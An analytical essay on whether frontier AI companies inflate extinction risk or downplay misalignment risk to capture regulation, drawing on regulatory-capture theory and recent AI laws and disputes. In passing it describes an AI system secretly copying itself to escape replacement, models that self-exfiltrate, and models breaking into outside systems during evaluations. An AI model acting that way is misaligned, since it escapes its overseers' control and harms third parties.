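# Do frontier AI companies exaggerate or understate the risks of AI? The two regulatory-capture accounts

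## The two accusations and the terms they rest on

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their leaders often discuss the dangers of AI in interviews, before lawmakers and in documents for investors. The companies also lobby over the laws that will govern their products. Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some think the companies alarm governments for their own benefit. Hall et al. (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that alarm about catastrophe can justify regulation that entrenches the dominant firms. Others think the companies reassure governments, also for their own benefit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint even where development is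 risky for everyone else.

Critics who say AI companies exaggerate the risks and critics who say they understate them both call the offence regulatory capture. Although frightening a government and soothing it look like incompatible strategies, whether both groups can be right depends on exactly what each is alleging, and they seldom spell that out.

### What regulatory capture means

The idea comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules then work primarily for its benefit. He was disputing the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Industries usually seek control over who may enter the business rather than cash, because newcomers would come to share the cash. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that raised consumers' bills by about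 $5 billion a year. By Stigler's figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as much, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new one.

Some of his cases are more about harming a competitor than protecting a whole trade. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains, while trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", which means gaining from a measure that costs competitors more than it costs oneself.

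Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket treats the article's most famous sentence as an overclaim. Later writers often take their definition from a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dal Bó defines capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them.

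Neither sense quite fits AI. The broad one would include a company that talks a ministry out of an honest mistake, which is hardly wrongdoing. The narrow one requires a monopoly and an agency, but several firms compete to build frontier models, and much of the dispute is about whether to regulate them at all. A workable middle definition of regulatory capture is shifting regulation, or the decision whether to regulate, towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's.

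*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) distinguishes two kinds of capture. Entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, produces rules that burden rivals and newcomers more than the firms that sought them. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or prevents rules that the industry would otherwise have to obey. One of the book's examples of corrosive capture involves preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. The rulings gave those banks fewer rules to follow but did not shield them from new competitors.

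In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than efforts to expand regulation. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts the trend but thinks the word "capture" is no longer useful, because a firm that wants to weaken a regulation is not trying to seize it as a weapon. Moss and Carpenter reply that they prefer the broader definition. They and Posner disagree mostly about a word, but the choice has some practical importance in AI, where people often think only of barriers to entry when they hear "capture".

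*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" to mean established firms backing strict rules, such as licensing, to keep others out. But in the paper's 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, most experts worried more that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Seventeen interviews cannot settle which danger is larger, but they do show that specialists and public commentators were using one term for different fears. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since companies make them too, often against rules they don't want.

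### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler thought one could work out the real purpose of a law from its effects: find who gained, and you have found who wanted it. Carpenter and Moss reject this. Almost any regulation moves money around, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find some. On their definition capture also requires "the intent and action of the industry itself", and a convincing case has three parts:

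- an account of what the public interest would recommend, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wants;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A rule that suits an industry therefore does not by itself show capture, and neither does a motive. Carpenter and Moss compare the analyst to a detective who learns that a murdered man had quarrelled with his son. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it is not enough to convict him.

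Scholars with better evidence than most critics of AI companies have made this mistake. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railways, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' views. Historians have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. Many writers also cite the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band as a classic case, and attribute it to incumbent stations protecting themselves from competition. When Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, reviewed the record, they found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

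The same standard applies to recent claims about AI. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. This is useful evidence of how often such influence is reported, but it does not establish for each case that policy changed or that the companies caused the change.

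In AI, the hardest part of the standard to meet is the account of the public interest. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 distinct goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but agreeing on that goal doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is. Diagnosing capture therefore requires a judgment about the risk. For example, a licensing system that happens to shut out small firms may still serve the public if there is a real chance that advanced AI kills everyone, but it seems to serve the incumbents instead if that chance is negligible.

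### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most popular model of how safety rules come to serve business is from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Its example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for one day a week. Politicians get a respectable public reason from the Baptists and material support from the bootleggers, who would rather not be seen giving it.

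Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers usually support a rule because of its details more than the principle behind it. They want a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, though a Baptist might. His best real example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. This pleased environmental groups. It also pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because their cleaner western competitors lost their advantage.

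The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over public regulation, applies the model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that people inside an industry may share their worries, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules itself. That may be right about the costs to consumers, but it uses a looser definition of capture than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires a firm to knowingly push policy away from the public interest.

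The model also has no bearing on whether the Baptists' sermon is true, because drink can ruin families whoever profits from the closing laws. And it assumes that bootleggers and Baptists are different people. When an AI company warns of catastrophe and also stands to gain from the rules that would follow, it plays both parts. Yandle had seen something similar in the politics of climate change, where, he wrote, "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company in this position believes its own warnings.

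### Three kinds of danger

"AI risk" covers several kinds of risk, and the accusations concern different ones. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, as when someone with no training in biology gets a model to guide him through growing a dangerous virus. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends its developers did not intend, including resisting their control, as when a system learns that its operators plan to replace it and secretly copies itself to another server. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, also distinguishes malicious people from misaligned systems as sources of mass harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026) uses the repository to study how large companies respond to AI risks.

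Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Misalignment could cause extinction if AI systems far more capable than humans seized control of food and energy supplies for their own purposes. Misuse could in principle cause it too, for example if a cult used AI to engineer a pandemic. A company can therefore sound very worried about extinction without admitting that its own systems might disobey it.

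### The two accounts, stated exactly

According to the inflation account, frontier AI companies state a higher extinction risk than their leaders privately believe, because this helps them obtain rules that protect their market position. According to the downplaying account, they state a lower misalignment risk than their leaders privately believe, because this helps them avoid or weaken oversight.

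Each accusation alleges both a gap and a motive. The gap is a difference between what the company says and what its leaders believe. The motive is the alleged reason for the gap, and the simplest reading is that the company would have spoken differently if no regulation were at stake. Either can exist without the other. A company might exaggerate the power of its models to impress investors, without thinking about licensing. Another might be willing to lie for a favourable law but find that the truth is just as useful.

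Whether a company has captured regulation is also a separate question from whether it is honest about risk. A company could say exactly what it believes about extinction and still draft the details of a safety law so that only its rivals struggle to comply, which would be entry-barrier capture. A company that deliberately exaggerated the risk but failed to change policy would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires an actual shift in policy.

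People on both sides also tend to run together two ways of overstating or understating a risk. A statement can be above or below what the speaker believes, or above or below what is true. Write *s* for the risk a company states, *b* for the risk its leaders believe in and *t* for the true risk. Then

*s* − *t* = (*s* − *b*) + (*b* − *t*).

The left-hand side is how far the statement is from the truth. On the right, *s* − *b* is the gap both accounts concern, and *b* − *t* is honest error. The figures in the table are invented, and they work the same way for extinction and misalignment.

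| True risk (*t*) | Leaders believe (*b*) | Company states (*s*) | Gap (*s* − *b*) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 0 | Sincere, and too alarmed |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | +9 points | Inflating |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | −5 points | Downplaying, yet still above the truth |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 0 | Sincere, and too calm |

A critic who is confident that the true risk is 1% and hears a company say 10% cannot tell which of the top two rows applies. Showing that a warning is overblown, or that a reassurance is complacent, doesn't show whether the speaker believes it. People arguing over both accounts often overlook this. Critics who think extinction is a fantasy assume the warnings are a sales pitch, and critics who expect misalignment to be disastrous assume that nobody who works on these systems could honestly be calm about them.

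Real statements don't fit the table neatly. Companies seldom give percentages, so a gap between what they believe and what they say would mostly have to show up in what they stress and what they leave out. A company's chief executive, safety researchers and lobbyists may also hold quite different views. Treating the leaders' beliefs as the company's is a simplification, but the leaders decide what it says and what it lobbies for.

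## The claim that companies inflate extinction risk to win protective rules

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit them. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman answered "I love my current job" and offered to recommend other people.

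Readers of Stigler would have recognized this. An industry leader was asking for control over who may enter the business, and a senator was asking whether he might serve as the regulator. The inflation account developed around the request for entry controls.

Altman said very little about extinction that day, though. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and told the senators to think of GPT-4, his company's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". When another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He came closest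 to describing misalignment when he told Kennedy what regulators should test for. His example, according to SecurityWeek, was models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying themselves and escaping from their developer's computers.

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave the most prominence to two academics, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not call for licensing or any other specific law.

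### How the charge developed

Critics linked the hearing and the statement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did so within days, in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023) protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. That September another investor, Bill Gurley, showed an audience a headline about Altman's testimony. He complained that the leading firms were spreading a negative message about open-source AI "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat" (Fortune, 2023).

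That October, two well-known AI researchers made similar accusations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" in a post that Futurism quotes. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology firms were using the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about heavy regulation. Business Insider summarised him as saying that the companies were lying.

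Most of these critics also had something to gain. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. LeCun's employer gave its models away for others to download and modify, and Fortune (2023) presented his accusation as part of a lobbying contest between companies that gave their models away and companies that kept them closed. If having a stake in the outcome is enough to discredit a speaker, that applies to both camps.

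The critics were also making different accusations. Ng, at least as Business Insider put it, accused the companies of saying things they know to be untrue. Andreessen objected to a cartel built on "incorrect claims of AI risk", as quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, but people can sincerely believe incorrect claims. The inflation account requires that companies say things they don't believe, and only Ng's version alleges this.

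By 2025 the main target was Anthropic. That summer Amodei responded to the charge, often attributed to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, replied by warning about "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

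On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could benefit everyone. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the quarrel to SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic alone among the major AI companies had publicly supported. The lack of public support from the others suggests that most leading firms did not see the law as favouring them.

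The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". A company spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that whether regulation entrenches anybody "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks answered that any agency for approving models would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. In his view, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while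 Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

That last remark describes an honest disagreement about where the danger lies, which sits awkwardly with an accusation of fear-mongering.

### The argument in four premises

Taken apart, the inflation account needs all of the following:

1. Company leaders state a higher extinction risk than they believe in.
2. Alarm about extinction makes governments more willing to pass rules.
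3. Those rules cost rivals more than they cost the company that raised the alarm.
4. The company expects to gain more from the rules than it loses by alarming customers, investors and officials.

Critics spend most of their time on who would benefit from the rules, but the account fails if leaders believe their own warnings.

### Whether leaders believe their warnings

The best support for the claim that the companies are insincere is what they do. "Watch their actions, not their words," Andreessen advised. People who thought their product might kill everyone would presumably stop making it, but the companies build bigger versions every year.

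The inference works only if stopping would make the world safer. A leader who expects competitors to build the same thing a few months later may think, rightly or wrongly, that it is better to stay ahead of them. That belief is convenient for anyone who holds it, but it explains why they would keep building without lying about the danger. Andreessen himself counted the builders who warn of catastrophe among the Baptists and did not conclude that they were lying. He attributed their behaviour to vanity, quoting John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Wanting to seem important is a reason to exaggerate, but it is a separate motive from wanting regulation.

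The timing also counts against the account. Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal quoted months before he co-founded OpenAI, in early 2015, when he had no frontier AI company to protect. If he was inflating extinction risk to get a licensing law, the Senate hearing was the obvious place to do it. Yet when Blumenthal read out his warning, Altman, who was under oath, changed the subject to employment. His written evidence was no more alarming. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the committee that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks". Defenders of the account can reply that he let the senators raise the alarm and only had to agree with it. That is possible, but it would mean that he did not overstate the risk himself in the testimony that gave rise to the charge.

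Warnings have also come from people with no market position to defend, such as Hinton and Bengio, who had no frontier company to protect. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Employees often own shares, so they are not disinterested, but shareholders in a fast-growing company would not usually ask for a slowdown.

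The largest technology firms could most easily afford a licence, but their heads, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, mostly dismissed the risk of extinction in public after the 2023 statement. This weakens Ng's version of the account, which blames the biggest technology companies in general. The account is more plausible as a claim about three or four specialist AI developers, but even there its supporters have produced no case of a leader privately holding a lower estimate than the one he gives in public.

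### Whether alarm produces rules

The 2023 hearing seems to support this premise. The law firm Pillsbury listed senators from both parties who supported a new federal agency for AI, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Graham was openly impatient with IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, who wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for an agency. IBM was a far older incumbent than OpenAI, so its position suggests that incumbents don't all want the same thing. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement.

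However, it is hard to credit extinction rhetoric with the senators' demand for rules, because they mostly gave other reasons for it. They repeatedly said that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. Blumenthal's nightmare was unemployment. Others asked about elections, local news, lawsuits, privacy and music that imitated real performers. Kennedy did ask the witnesses to assume that somebody might use AI "to kill all of us", but almost no other senator raised that possibility.

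Congress did not create the agency either, despite support for it among senators at a hearing. More than three years later, Kahn cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and judged it true of federal law.

By mid-2026 the demand was stronger, which Axios attributes mainly to two developments. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security evaluations, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download for free, had reached the frontier. A break-in by a company's own model is a different kind of evidence from a forecast, which the company might be suspected of exaggerating.

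A company that uses fear to get a licensing system also risks getting rules it never wanted, because alarm makes government intervention more likely but doesn't determine what form it takes.

### Whom the rules would burden

Safety rules could protect large developers from smaller competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require, and most start-ups don't, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes. The same article notes that the people with the most money and computing power are lobbying hardest for regulation.

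The companies have usually asked for rules that exempt small firms, which counts against this claim. Altman told the Senate that a new law must not stop small companies, open-source projects or individual researchers. He suggested licensing only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or those that could do dangerous things such as help create new biological agents. GeekWire noted that he wanted scrutiny mainly for the few developers able to train the largest models, including his own company. Amodei made the same defence in 2026, pointing to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

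These exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about open models. A small firm that builds on a free model depends on a developer rich enough to train it, and that developer might well be above the threshold. A rule for the most capable models could apply to competitors such as Meta in 2023 and the makers of Kimi K3 in 2026. How much a threshold favours incumbents depends on compliance costs and how each law is drafted, which both camps leave out of their slogans.

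### What alarm costs the company that raises it

Very few industries advertise their product as a threat to human survival, and one would expect a company that does so to lose business. For exaggeration to be worthwhile, the expected gain has to exceed that loss. Let *p* be the amount by which exaggerating raises the chance of a protective rule, *G* what the rule would be worth to the company, and *C* what the extra alarm costs it. Exaggerating pays only if

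*pG* > *C*.

Some protective rules would pass even without exaggeration, so a company benefits from exaggerating only as far as it makes a rule more likely. As a hypothetical example, if a rule were worth $10 billion to a company and exaggeration made it five percentage points more likely, the exaggeration would be worth $500 million.

Supporters of the account can say that *C* has been close to zero. The senators thanked Altman for his candour. Anthropic talks about danger more than any of its competitors, yet it had annualised revenue of $65 billion by August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn. The rate was $47 billion in May and less than a seventh of the August figure at the end of 2025. Customers were evidently not frightened off, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion. Some critics go further and think that fear sells the product, which is a different theory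 from regulatory capture.

Officials have treated Anthropic more harshly. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company sought assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March 2026. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic says the episode has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*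 (2026).

Two courts have disagreed on whether this was punishment for speaking. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations and blocked the two wider bans. She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, which Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports as a finding of "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic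 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

On 12 June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after working with the company for two weeks to ensure what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "alignment" with American interests.

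Eighteen days is a long delay for an AI company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that a model earns good margins only in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves the company less time to recover its costs. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the June restrictions are weak evidence that the government was penalizing Anthropic for what it says. They are better evidence that a government worried about powerful models restricts the companies that make them, and any company that spreads alarm should expect such restrictions.

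None of this has persuaded the critics, and Sacks renewed his accusation in August, after the designation and the export controls. The Pentagon says it acted on an operational problem, and the appeals court agreed. Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with "ideological posturing". That complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because a company that gives up government business over a principle is not acting like one that invents dangers for profit.

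Critics have a better reply. Anthropic displeased the Pentagon by refusing contract terms, saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Neither reason is about extinction. The company's willingness to lose money over those limits is good evidence that it cared about them, but only indirect evidence that its leaders believe their gravest forecasts. A company's motive also has to be judged by the losses it foresaw when it spoke, and nobody at the friendly 2023 Senate hearing had much reason to expect a blacklisting.

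Baker's complaint weakens this account more than he seems to have intended. He blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to new data centres, which every frontier company needs. Amodei disputes that he is the main cause. But if Baker is right, the warnings are hurting Amodei's own business, and critics who call them a calculated commercial strategy have to show that the benefit of protective rules would outweigh that harm.

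### Distant danger as a diversion

Another group of critics accepts that the companies exaggerate but thinks they do it to avoid rules, the same motive that the downplaying account gives them. On this view, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation, and so delays laws that would address them. Matteo Wong argued this in *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, published in *The Atlantic* in June 2023, days after the extinction statement. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this is a theory of corrosive capture.

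The fullest recent version of this claim comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research into the harms of smoking. Most industries have since copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new method, flooding the debate with possible future disasters, whereas even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks.

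His evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement that September and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. He writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

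The sequence is suggestive, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. He also doesn't show that von der Leyen would have defended the AI Act more firmly if nobody had mentioned extinction. If the companies hoped to escape the act by frightening Europe, they didn't succeed. It became law in 2024, with binding duties for uses such as hiring software and extra duties aimed specifically at companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Negotiators settled those extra duties several months after the extinction statement.

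Part of the argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

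With a sample of that size, the experiments would probably have detected a large diversion effect on public opinion. They are weaker evidence against an effect on lawmakers. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a parliament has limited time and a minister can announce only so many initiatives. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of summits and open letters. A defender of the diversion theory could therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's results and still argue that the effect occurs among lawmakers.

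The Senate hearing is a small test of that reply, and it counts slightly against the theory. Blumenthal raised the extinction quotation himself, yet his colleagues spent most of the session on harms that were already happening or clearly coming. The hearing took place before the extinction statement made the subject respectable, so later hearings may have gone differently. To support the theory, proponents would need to identify a specific rule on discrimination, fraud or privacy that lawmakers dropped because they were focused on extinction. Kayser-Bril's best candidate is the AI Act. The order of von der Leyen's statements fits his account, but he gives no evidence that the first led to the second.

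## Whether safety rules protect large developers from competition

The inflation account holds only if safety rules hurt a large developer's rivals more than they hurt the developer. Economists worked out long ago when a rule can have this effect. Whether AI safety laws have it depends mainly on which companies they cover and what they require.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

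*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can harm its competitors. It can cut its prices until they give up, but because it is larger, it loses money faster than they do. Or it can raise their costs. Rivals with higher costs immediately produce less, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more even if none of them leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

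If the rule does cost the dominant firm something, it still gains as long as

Δ*p* > Δ*c*.

Here Δ*p* is the rise in the price at which it can sell its present output once its rivals have cut back, and Δ*c* is the rise in its own average cost per unit. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price rise depends on how much the rule adds to the rivals' marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit:

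Δ*p* = Δ*m* / [1 + *e* / (*f* × (1 − *k*))],

where Δ*m* is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost, *e* is how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price goes up, *f* is how strongly rivals expand when it goes up, and *k* is the dominant firm's market share. To take invented numbers, let *k* be 60%, *e* be 1 and *f* be 2.5. A rule that adds $4 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers are three times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only $1.

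An incumbent gains little from a safety rule if its customers can switch to a free AI model that the rule doesn't cover, because they won't accept much of a price increase.

Salop and Scheffman also show that a rule can increase companies' profits even when it costs every company the same amount. If barriers already keep newcomers out and customers have few alternatives, an equal cost can raise prices by more than it raises average costs. So a company accused of capture can't refute the charge just by pointing out that it would have to comply too.

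Most AI safety duties, such as writing policies and employing security staff, cost roughly the same however many customers a developer has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to charge more for each query, so it protects incumbents mainly by driving some firms out and discouraging others from starting.

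### A fixed cost, with and without a threshold

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if the law covers everyone | If it covers only revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
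| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the version without a threshold, the share of revenue that the smallest firm gives up is 400 times the share that the largest firm does. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to supervise AI in the way that banking is supervised, warns of this case, in which "only large labs can afford to comply".

The threshold exempts start-ups and leaves the burden heaviest on companies that have just crossed it. Such a company may be a more serious competitor to the largest developers than any start-up. A company approaching the threshold also has a reason to hesitate. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $100 million in sales to earn back the $20 million. A fast-growing AI company would probably not hesitate for long, but a slower one might.

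The heaviest burden also depends on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of $100 million instead of $500 million, it would be 20% of revenue.

### Whom the actual laws cover

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, because he thought it too broad to be effective, GovTech reports. He signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and then amended it to resemble SB 53. All these bills, like the main federal bill, start from the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

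| Law | Status | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed | Over 10²⁶ operations | Training cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, California | In force as state law | Over 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted, then amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Bill, July 2026 version | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within 36 months |

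SB 1047 applied to models based on their cost, regardless of the developer's revenue. A well-funded startup with no customers would have had to comply in full if it trained a large enough model.

SB 53 places lighter requirements on such a company. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and report regularly on models they use internally. The revenue test counts affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant must meet these additional requirements too.

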